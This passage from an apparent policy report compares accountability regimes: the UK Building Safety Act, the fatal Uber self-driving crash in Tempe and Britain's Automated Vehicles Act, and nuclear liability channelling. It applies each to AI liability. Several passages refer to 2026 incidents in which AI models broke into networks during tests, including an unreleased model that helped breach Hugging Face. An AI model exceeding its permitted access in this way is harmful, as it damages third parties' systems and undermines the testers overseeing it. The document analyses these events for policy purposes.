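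2. The council applies to the Building Safety Regulator, which assesses the design and the team. Work cannot start without its approval. This stage is called gateway 2 (gateway 1, for new towers, is a fire safety check at the planning stage).
3. If someone later proposes a cheaper panel, the team must record the change and, for a major one, get the regulator's approval first. At Grenfell the project had switched from zinc panels to Arconic's largely to save money.
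4. When the work is finished, the council applies for a completion certificate at gateway 3, with signed declarations from the designer and the contractor. Nobody may move into a new tower before this stage.
5. The accountable person receives the "golden thread", a digital record of what is in the building and why, and must keep it up to date.

The Act therefore names a lead party for each stage of a building's life, and the record is meant to pass information from one stage to the next. The Act also lets people sue manufacturers whose misleading claims helped to make a home unfit to live in, and cases about cladding can go back 30 years.

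### An owner is not an overseer

The accountable person has the power that Thompson said the first national intelligence director lacked. An owner controls the budget, can order repairs and can dismiss the managing agent. But Thompson wanted overseers who were independent and had no other job, and an owner meets neither condition. An owner may have to pay for any fault it finds, so it has a reason not to look hard for faults.

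Owners may not be knowledgeable either. Some towers belong to resident-run companies whose directors are volunteers. The government's original bill would have required a building safety manager for each tower, which was close to Thompson's idea. Ministers dropped the requirement in 2022, mainly because residents would have had to pay for it.

The regulator is closer to being independent. It began inside the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and became a separate body under the housing ministry in January 2026. The government presents this as a step towards the single regulator that the inquiry recommended. It accepted the recommendation only in principle, because it thought a regulator that also tested and certified products would have a conflict of interest. That objection is fair, but the new arrangement also has a conflict. The housing ministry is under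 pressure to get 1.5 million homes built, and it now sponsors the body that can block new towers. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict, because it both promoted and policed drilling.

### Approval times and enforcement

By law the regulator has 12 weeks to decide a gateway 2 application for a new tower and eight weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to an extension. It usually takes much longer. The figures below, for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, come from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

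| | Decisions | Approved | Median weeks | Legal limit in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New towers and conversions | 42 | 95 per cent | 20 | 12 for a new tower |
| Cladding and other external repairs | 122 | 93 per cent | 32 | 8 |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 91 per cent | 30 | 8 |
| Hospital work | 21 | 86 per cent | 20 | 8 |

These figures are a great improvement. The regulator set up an Innovation Unit in August 2025 to speed up its decisions. Over the following year, the unit's approval rate rose from 39 to 91 per cent and its median time fell from 43 weeks to 22, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). The higher rate may mean that applicants now send better plans, that the regulator helps them more, or that it is easier to satisfy. The published numbers are not enough to distinguish these explanations.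 They can also slightly overstate the regulator's performance. For example, an approval rate of 85 per cent in one set of spring figures excluded 12 applications that were invalid or that applicants had withdrawn (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

The queue has not shrunk. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data, October 2025* (2025) recorded 152 live new-build applications, and by November 2026 there were 183, though the later figure includes conversions. This is partly because developers hurried to apply before a new levy began on 1 October. They submitted 64 applications in September and six in October.

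No new tower has yet gone through the whole system. *Latest building control approval application data* (2026), from the building-cost data firm BCIS, notes that no new-build project that passed gateway 2 has an active application at gateway 3. The regulator did make 42 gateway 3 decisions in the autumn, with a median approval time of 21 weeks against a limit of eight. It sent back 11 of them as invalid, for faults such as missing safety documents.

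All these numbers measure the regulator's work, and they provide little evidence of whether accountable persons look after their buildings better than owners did before. The obvious evidence would be how often the regulator finds accountable persons in breach and what it does in response. The regulator has promised to publish enforcement figures but had not done so by November.

The slow repair of dangerous cladding suggests that naming an owner was not enough. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reports that the government was monitoring 4,697 blocks for possible work in the autumn, 12 per cent more than in January. Some of the rise may come from finding more affected blocks. In November, a committee of MPs was considering a further bill meant to speed up the repairs (Apps, 2026, *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*). Lawyers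 quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect the bill to put more pressure on owners and help them recover costs from others, but think some of the main practical causes of delay will remain.

### Did the Act slow building and move only paperwork?

Developers complained that the new regime held up housebuilding, and they were right that approvals were slow. In July 2026 London had its strongest recovery since the gateway 2 bottlenecks eased, while registrations of new homes across the country fell by 4 per cent, according to Construction Enquirer's *London house building stirs as national starts slide again* (2026). But the regulator was not the only obstacle, since developers had not begun work on 24,833 of the homes that had cleared gateway 2 by November, about as many as were under construction. Slow approvals can also endanger residents,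 who may have to live in buildings with dangerous cladding while the owner waits for permission to remove it.

However, the delay is a poor argument against having an accountable person, because that person's duties apply to occupied buildings and don't require anyone to wait for permission to build. Parliament could have made someone accountable for every tower without creating gateway 2, or created it and staffed it properly from the start.

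A more serious complaint is that the Act requires owners to document and understand their buildings but does not supply the engineers who could explain the buildings to them. In the Building Safety Regulator's October 2025 data on delayed new-build cases in London, building inspectors accounted for 15 of the hold-ups, structural engineers for nine, fire engineers for five and the applicant for ten. The regulator blamed a persistent national shortage of people with the right technical skills.

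Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* describes the final approval as a test of record-keeping. After Grenfell, many owners did not know what was on their walls, and they could have found out quickly from a proper golden thread. But a record contains only what people put into it, so even a perfect one for Grenfell would have included the certificate for Arconic's panels but not the tests that Arconic kept to itself.

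The government has ordered a review of the whole regime. EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Jennifer Rubin will lead it and will take evidence until 17 January 2027. The review will also examine the oversight of construction products, according to Business Quarter's *Government launches independent review of building safety* (2026).

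### A tower stays where it is

It is easy to put somebody in charge of a building because it stands on one site and usually has one main owner, who can send an engineer to open up the wall. A building also changes slowly, and the residents would notice if someone replaced the cladding. In the medicine case, by contrast, the cloud provider replaced the model on a Friday night, and the hospital group had no way to inspect the inner workings of either version.

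An AI model is more like Arconic's panel than like the tower. One company makes it, and many others build it into products that the maker never sees. Applying the Building Safety Act's approach to AI would mean naming an accountable person for each product, such as the hospital's assistant. That would fill one gap in the medicine case, because somebody would have had the task of checking the doses after every version change. But the accountable person would still depend on the developer to disclose its test results, as tower owners depended on Arconic.

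A developer that runs its own model can correct every copy at once, whereas thousands of blocks of flats may need separate repairs, each with its own owner, contractor and place in the regulator's queue. But the developer can also introduce a fault into every copy at once, and an accountable person for one product that uses the model could not stop it.

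## Self-driving cars and the company that answers for the driving

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Uber and the state of Arizona both helped make the crash possible, but Vasquez was the only one a court punished. Britain has since passed a law under which a company, instead of the person in the driver's seat, answers for how a self-driving car drives.

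### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

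| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
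| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, but it held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to expect this.

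Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was also meant to let the operator take over, but the car gave Vasquez no alert when it began. By the time it ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

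The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during tests because the two companies' radars might interfere. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that both systems could run together. No federal standard required emergency braking, so Uber had broken no rule by disabling it.

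### A distracted driver and an unprepared company

Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

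The board also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's.

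People are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, which is known as automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber could hardly claim it did not foresee a distracted driver, because in less than a year it had caught 18 drivers breaking its rule on phones and had dismissed nine of them. Thompson does not accept this kind of ignorance as an excuse.

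Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test its self-driving cars. It required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary. In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, a division that works badly when the car does some of the driving. The federal road safety agency had asked developers for voluntary reports on their safety measures. By late 2019 it had received 16, although 62 developers had permits to test in California alone.

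Herzberg contributed too, in the board's view. She crossed where signs forbade it, and she had taken enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement.

### One conviction

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a short letter, the county's prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons. Her decision removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to the first office.

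Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on a second phone beside her. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only".

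Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona test programme. Since Vasquez pleaded guilty and Uber faced no charges, no criminal trial examined how the company had run its tests. The NTSB had examined that closely, but it does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. In Bovens's terms, the NTSB was a forum that understood Uber's conduct but could not impose consequences. The prosecutors, who could, gave a one-sentence explanation for not charging the company.

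### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way. When the system fails, people blame the nearest human, who had only limited control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation.

The law can create a crumple zone by naming the wrong lead party. An American aviation rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though computers now do most of the flying. Elish discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, stalled the plane. American news reports focused on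 the pilots, although Airbus had known that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25 radiation machine, which had no crumple zone. Its operators could not have known that it was malfunctioning, and by the time the public heard of the overdoses, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry.

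Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, but wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The later findings make Vasquez a weaker example, because she had a real chance to prevent the death and was not doing the work Uber paid her for. But she had no say over the disabled brakes, the silent one-second pause or the decision to send her out alone. She deserved some blame, but on Zimmerman's view of shared guilt, her blame does not reduce Uber's.

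Uber had in effect made Vasquez responsible for the whole car's safety while giving her control of only the steering wheel and pedals. The accountable person for a tower can at least order repairs. Naming a lead party therefore helps only if that party controls the things most likely to cause the harm, and in a self-driving car those are mostly in the software.

### What a company must show in Britain

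The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, followed a joint review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms. Under the Act, the transport secretary may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the car can do this, such as on motorways in dry weather.

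Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test. It could be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. Its responsibility lasts as long as the car is authorised, so it covers later software updates as well as the original design. A public register names the company, so a victim would know whom to approach, unlike the maintainer in the matplotlib incident.

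The Act also requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve before the department can authorise any car. The statement must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe this as a "safety ambition", and applying it to a particular car will take judgement. But British courts have long judged drivers by what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, so the standard already has some content. It would have been fairly easy to apply in Tempe, where an attentive human would probably have stopped in time. The EU's AI Act sets no such benchmark for accuracy.

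The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the car commits a single traffic offence, and can suspend it on suspicion while investigating. The department can also demand documents, and can demand interviews with anyone who has done paid work for the company "in whatever capacity", which may include contractors, even if they have no other connection with the UK. A company that ignores a demand for information commits an offence, whereas Casar could only write to Anthropic and complain about the answer.

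Companies also have a duty of candour. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false information about a car's safety or withholds safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. The department may require a company to nominate a person, with their consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. A rule like this might have led Arconic to disclose the fire tests it kept from its certifier. Nominating a person also comes close to Thompson's proposal to name people in advance, though this person is responsible for the company's information and not for the safety of its cars.

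Separate inspectors will investigate crashes to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. Britain will also give another authority the power to act against the company, whereas in Arizona nobody was clearly responsible for doing so.

### Taking over from the car

The person sitting at the controls of an authorised car is its "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user commits no offence through the way it drives, but must still meet other duties, such as keeping it insured. The car may issue a "transition demand", asking the user to take over by a deadline. The Act requires the department to set rules, as far as is reasonably practicable, so that users have enough time to prepare and take control. In Tempe, the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car must keep driving safely until the deadline and must cope safely if nobody responds.

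A crumple zone could still form at this handover, because the user generally loses the immunity once the deadline for taking over has passed. If the user has fallen asleep and the car then stops in a dangerous place, the company may blame the user for not waking, and the user may blame the company for where the car stopped. The user has the better argument because the car is required to cope when the user doesn't take over, but only if the detailed rules make that requirement demanding.

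For cars with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Suppose a driverless taxi stops on a tram line because of a software fault and stays there for ten minutes because the operator's control room is short of staff. The authorised entity answers for the stop, and the operator answers for the delay in dealing with it. This division is sensible, but it creates two lead parties, each with a reason to stress the other's part in the incident. The problem is smaller where one company does both jobs.

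### The insurer pays first

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anybody was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. Other parties therefore remain liable, unlike under channelling, which directs all liability to one party. The law firm CMS's commentary *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that the government will be able to order authorised companies and operators to make amends when they break the rules, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

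The advantage is that an injured cyclist doesn't have to work out whether the radar, the map or the braking software failed. The insurer takes on that dispute, and has the money and experts to pursue it. But the insurer recovers only what it can prove under ordinary liability law, which may be hard to apply to software. If a case costs more to bring than it is worth, the insurer may raise premiums instead, and car owners will pay for the developer's mistake.

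The British scheme assigns each purpose of responsibility to a different party. The insurer compensates the victim, the authorised company keeps the car safe, and the inspectors explain what happened. This seems better than relying on one court case for all three, since victims need money long before anyone has established the cause of a complicated crash.

### The Tempe crash under British rules

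Uber's car relied on someone watching the road, so it was not self-driving in the Act's sense. It would not have qualified for authorisation, Vasquez would not have been a user-in-charge, and the insurer-first rule would not have applied. As the safety driver of a test car, Vasquez could have faced prosecution under ordinary driving law, much as she did in Arizona. The scheme deals with finished products, and the car that killed Herzberg was a prototype. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for prototypes, such as the unreleased model that helped to breach Hugging Face.

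The scheme would make much more difference if Uber had declared the same car finished and somehow got it authorised.

| | Tempe in 2018 | The same car with a British authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Uber did not have to apply | The transport secretary must judge the car safe enough |
| Watching the road | Vasquez's job | Nobody's job |
| Criminal liability for the driving | Vasquez | Not the user |
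| Consequences for the company | No charges; Arizona stopped its tests | It could lose its authorisation, pay a penalty or be prosecuted for hiding safety information |
| Compensation | A settlement with Uber | The insurer pays, possibly less a share for Herzberg's own fault |
| Investigation | The NTSB, without blame | Inspectors, without blame |

The car should have failed at the first of these steps. Pedestrians in Britain may legally cross most roads anywhere, so a competent assessor would soon have found that the software did not account for this.

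The Act might change criminal responsibility for the death less than one would expect. Its offences mainly cover companies that mislead or obstruct the government, and Uber was careless, but not dishonest, in leaving its cameras unwatched and having no safety plan. Prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter, but it is difficult to prove, so a crash like this might end with nobody convicted. Some people will find that worse than convicting Vasquez alone. The outcome is defensible if the company actually loses its authorisation, because that would protect pedestrians more than putting a safety driver on probation.

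### Still waiting for the rules

Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (July 2024) predicted that self-driving cars would probably be on British roads by 2026. A year later, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025) explained that only the Act's general provisions were in force. Almost everything else depended on detailed regulations that the government had yet to make. Carrilho's guide on the website Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

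The delay matters for judging the scheme because the Act leaves so much to those regulations. They will determine, for example, how much money counts as good financial standing and how long a driver gets to take over. The department will also have to show that it can assess software as complicated as Uber's. The Building Safety Regulator's queues suggest that even a well-designed approval system can struggle if it lacks specialists.

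### Could the scheme work for AI?

The British scheme relies on a defined task, a standard for doing it well and a permission the government can withdraw. Elish asks how anyone could certify an "unbounded system", and leaves the question to future research. The Act sets bounds for cars by authorising each one only for particular places and conditions.

The same approach could work for some AI products. In the medicine case, a regulator might authorise the hospital's assistant to answer questions about doses in English only, and require it to refer everyone else to a pharmacist. One named company would have to show that each new version of the model still met the standard before patients used it. The standard could be that of a careful and competent pharmacist, whose work people already know how to judge. The company would need a contract that let it refuse or delay a new version, and the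 risk of losing its authorisation would give it a strong reason to insist on that contract.

A small software company might fail to get such a contract or to pass a financial test. The role would then pass to a larger firm, perhaps the developer. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but fewer companies could afford to offer medical products.

A general-purpose model seems much harder to authorise than a self-driving car. The same model may draft letters, write software and, during a test, break into networks, so a regulator has no single task to define and no one kind of competent human to compare it with. The regulator could ban particular actions, such as attacking other people's computers, but such bans would not set a standard of good conduct for everything the model does.

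Licensing AI developers is an old idea by the field's standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. Critics replied that licensing would protect the large companies that could afford to comply. Revoking a licence could also be difficult in practice. When a government suspends one type of car, its owners can usually take another car or a bus, but suspending a widely used model could disable thousands of products in one afternoon, including some in hospitals. A regulator might hesitate even with good reason. If the model's weights were public, people could keep running their own copies despite a suspension.

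Reed and colleagues' objection to putting every duty on one party also applies here, since an authorised company would answer for parts it did not make. But the objection is weaker than usual because a company takes on the role by choice, the government checks beforehand that it is capable, and the company can refuse to answer for a product whose suppliers will not cooperate. Holding a company responsible for a connector it knew nothing about is less unfair if it has promised the government that it understands the whole product.

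Mistakes are also easier to see on a road. Other drivers and traffic cameras can record a car that runs a red light, but if an AI gives a patient the wrong dose in a private conversation, the patient may be the only witness. An AI regulator that wanted to withdraw permissions would therefore depend heavily on what companies reported, so the duty of candour is perhaps the most useful part of the Act to copy.

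The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so authorising finished products would not have prevented them. The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe fit those cases better. The board wanted Arizona to make every developer submit a plan for preventing crashes and dealing with inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it before any test on public roads. Pennsylvania had already adopted a voluntary version. All six developers testing there had applied for a permit, and the state asked each of them for more information before approving its application. In a similar review of hacking tests, experts could ask a developer and its evaluation partner, before the first run, which of them would check that the internet connection was closed.

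## Placing all liability on one party, from nuclear power to AI

Suppose five firms each control part of an AI product that could cause $1 billion of harm. One of them could take a $3 million precaution that lowers the probability of the harm by one percentage point, which saves $10 million in expected losses. The precaution is worth taking, but the firm will compare its cost with the firm's own expected savings, which depend on who has to pay for the harm.

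| Who pays for the harm | What the precaution saves the firm | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|
| All five firms, a fifth each | $2 million | No |
| This firm alone, if it can afford to | $10 million | Yes |
| This firm alone, if it has only $200 million | $2 million | No |
| This firm's insurer, which checks precautions and prices them | $10 million in lower premiums | Yes |
| This firm's insurer, which cannot check | Nothing | No |

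A firm with $200 million declines to take the precaution because it cannot lose more than it has, so it is in the same position as a firm that owes only a fifth of the loss. Placing the whole loss on one party therefore works only if that party can pay or has a competent insurer. That party must also be able to take the precaution. In the medicine case, the hospital group could not retrain the model even if the law made it pay for everything.

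Courts can solve the problem without choosing a single party if they can tell how careful each firm was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless, and skipping a $3 million precaution that would save $10 million is careless. A firm that expects to pay for the whole harm if it skips the precaution, and nothing otherwise, will take the precaution as long as it has enough assets at stake. The rule works better for a lorry with worn brakes than for an AI system, where a court may have to decide years later whether the testing team should have thought to test the system in Portuguese.

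Contracts can help too. Each of the five firms gains $2 million from the precaution, so each could pay $600,000 towards it and still be better off. Or the firm that controls the precaution could agree to cover the others' losses in return for a higher price. But either arrangement requires the firms to know about the precaution and be able to bargain over it, and the hospital group had never dealt with the testing firm. The standard contracts that Cobbe, Veale and Singh described mostly shift losses towards small customers, who can do the least to prevent them.

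### Why the operator pays for a nuclear accident

Many companies design, build, supply and maintain a nuclear power station, and after an accident it could take years to establish whose weld or pump had failed. Nuclear law avoids this question by "channelling" all liability to the operator, the company that holds the licence, regardless of who caused the accident.

WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from the nuclear transport industry, sets out the rules that the international conventions share. Victims must show that the accident caused their loss, but not that anyone was at fault. They can claim only from the operator. Most countries limit how much the operator owes, and the operator must hold insurance or other financial security. Claims usually expire after ten years, though the newer treaties allow thirty for injuries. Governments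 often add public money once the operator's share runs out.

Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, explain that the system was created mainly to protect American suppliers from lawsuits, not to make anyone more careful. A 1959 study by Harvard Law School and an industry group had concluded that the easiest way to do this was to abolish victims' claims against suppliers altogether. Faure and Vanden Borre accept that channelling saves legal costs, because victims do not have to pursue several defendants at once. But they doubt that this saving outweighs the harm to safety when a supplier knows that no victim can sue it.

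Channelling also gives courts less reason to find out what caused an accident. If the operator owes the same sum whether its own staff or a valve manufacturer made the mistake, a judge hearing a claim does not have to decide which it was. The victim gets paid, but someone other than the court has to investigate the cause.

The amounts vary widely. Those below come mainly from the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an industry guide with figures for April 2026, and from the Congressional Research Service (2025).

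| | Who pays first | Who pays next |
|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels conventions (mainly western Europe) | The operator, at least €700 million | The country where the accident happened, up to a total of €1.2 billion, then all member countries together, up to €1.5 billion |
| Revised Vienna Convention | The operator, at least about $420 million | The state, if it chooses |
| United States | The operator's insurer, $500 million | All reactor operators together, up to about $15.8 billion |
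| Japan | The operator, without limit, but with compulsory cover of only ¥120 billion | A state-backed fund |

A separate treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adds an international fund. The convention had 12 members by April, including the United States, Japan, India and, since October 2025, Britain.

Fukushima showed that compulsory cover may pay for only a small part of the compensation after an accident. By late 2025, people evacuated after the 2011 accident had received more than ¥11 trillion, about 90 times the ¥120 billion that Japanese law required the operator, Tepco, to have available. Tepco's liability had no limit, but it could not pay this much itself, so the government set up a new body to provide the money, using special bonds and contributions from the other nuclear companies. Japan's Board of Audit reported in 2022 that Tepco's repayments could take up to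 42 years. The World Nuclear Association blames much of the cost on the government's decision to keep people away for years from areas with low radiation. Even if that is right, and compensation should have been a tenth as large, it would still have been about nine times the compulsory cover.

### America's shared pool

The American system is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to the end of 2065. The Act originally required the operator to carry $60 million of cover, and the government provided another $500 million. Since 1975 the industry has gradually taken over the government's share. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million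 per reactor, and a further 5 per cent if that is not enough. With 95 reactors in the scheme, total cover comes to about $16.3 billion, and Congress decides what to do if damages exceed that.

The United States uses economic channelling rather than channelling in the strict sense. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance must cover the supplier as well. Faure and Vanden Borre prefer this to the international system because suppliers can still be held legally liable. The practical difference may be smaller than they suggest, since a supplier covered by the operator's insurance has little to fear from a lawsuit unless the insurer can recover the money from it.

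The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 tested the scheme's first layer. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later sent back what they had not spent. The insurers also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can get money to people quickly, but the costs were far too small to reach the shared second layer.

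That second layer repeats the problem of the five firms on a larger scale. If one reactor caused $10 billion of damage, its insurer would pay the first $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors would share the rest, at $100 million per reactor. If the company at fault owned only that reactor, it would pay about 1 per cent of the damage beyond its insurance, the same as a company whose only reactor had run perfectly. Safety therefore also has to depend on other things, such as the regulator's rules and the operator's wish not to lose an expensive power station.

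Sharing the cost of an accident also gives operators a reason to watch one another. They belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and passes on good practice. When one company's two top executives ignored its warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the company's board and the regulator, which led to both executives being dismissed. The title of Joseph Rees's 1996 book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the arrangement well.

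Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. Estimates of its value vary widely. One study put the cumulative value at $111 billion by 1988, and two other economists thought this figure was at least four times too high. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from new plants. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is, and the same will be true of AI.

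### India's suppliers

For fifteen years, India tried to protect victims through channelling while still holding suppliers responsible. Under a 2010 law, the operator compensated the victims but could then recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident, even if their contract did not provide for it. The nuclear industry had warned that this would make India an outlier, according to Brookings' *Liability Legislation for Indian Nuclear Energy Business Is Enacted*.

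In December 2025 India replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which also opens nuclear power to private companies. PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary* explains that the new law removes the operator's right to recover money from suppliers for defective equipment. An operator can now claim from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the damage on purpose. The operator's liability ranges from 1 billion to 30 billion rupees, depending on the reactor's size, and the central government is liable for the rest. CSIS's *Back in Play* points out that American companies can now compete for Indian reactor contracts.

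LiveLaw's *Shared Liability* objects that the old rule was a critical incentive for safety because suppliers knew they would pay for defects. Indeed, a supplier that pays nothing for an accident saves nothing by preventing one, unless the operator insists on the precaution or pays for it. *Opening the Door to Nuclear Investment* (2026) describes the reform as a policy trade-off between holding suppliers to account and attracting them.

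India's experience cannot show how much the old rule improved safety, because American suppliers largely stayed away and there was little chance to see whether the threat of liability made them build better reactors. The threat was also modest, since an operator could recover no more than it had paid, and the 2010 law capped that at 15 billion rupees per accident, far less than the damage at Fukushima. Suppliers do seem to dislike even a small liability when they can avoid it by selling elsewhere.

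The new system is just as untested. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences because it was still drafting the rules (WebIndia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026)). The draft rules would partly make up for the lost liability. A foreign reactor design would need approval from the regulator in its country of origin, and a plant of that design would already have to be running somewhere. Experts would review the liability limits every five years (The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026)).

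If suppliers don't have to pay for accidents, safety depends more on the regulator. A group of former officials and scientists has challenged the regulator's independence in India's Supreme Court. Their lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, argued in August that the Atomic Energy Commission, which he said runs the country's nuclear plants, should not choose the committee that recommends the regulator's members. He also objected to the limits on liability. Roy's *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents* reports the Chief Justice's reply that no statutory limit would stop a constitutional court from awarding fair compensation. The Court has asked the government for its position and has not yet ruled. If it adopts the Chief Justice's view, victims will be better protected, but insurers and investors could no longer rely on the limits meant to attract them.

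### Making AI developers pay

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version of the nuclear system for developers of the most advanced AI models. It would cover only "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable for these events, up to a limit and without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance. Smaller harms, such as the two deaths in the medicine case, would stay under ordinary law.

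Nuclear law makes the company that runs the reactor pay for harm and protects the company that designed it, whereas Trout's proposal would make the model's developer pay and protect the companies that use the model. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that users can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous and developers know more about them than anyone else does. This is plausible when the harm comes from a flaw in the model itself. Many developers also run their own models, so they are partly operators. But the objection that Indian critics raised about suppliers would then apply to hospitals, software companies and testing firms, which would have less reason to be careful.

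If the break-ins of 2026 had counted as critical occurrences, Trout's rule would have made Anthropic pay for them and excused Irregular. Anthropic had already said that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, so the rule would mostly have turned a voluntary commitment into a legal liability. Irregular would have had one less reason to check its connections, though it would still have feared losing customers.

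Trout gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory. Developers could not pay for a catastrophe out of their own funds. The fastest-moving companies may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for the risk now, whatever they believe about it. Insurers would have too few past disasters to calculate premiums from, so they would have to study how accidents might happen, inspect developers and advise them. Nuclear insurers already send engineers to inspect plants. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover so large a risk, so they would not lose customers to a rival by being strict.

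An insurer covering every developer might also have spotted the pattern across Irregular's customers in 2026. But it would have needed reports to compare, and nobody noticed the earliest break-in for months.

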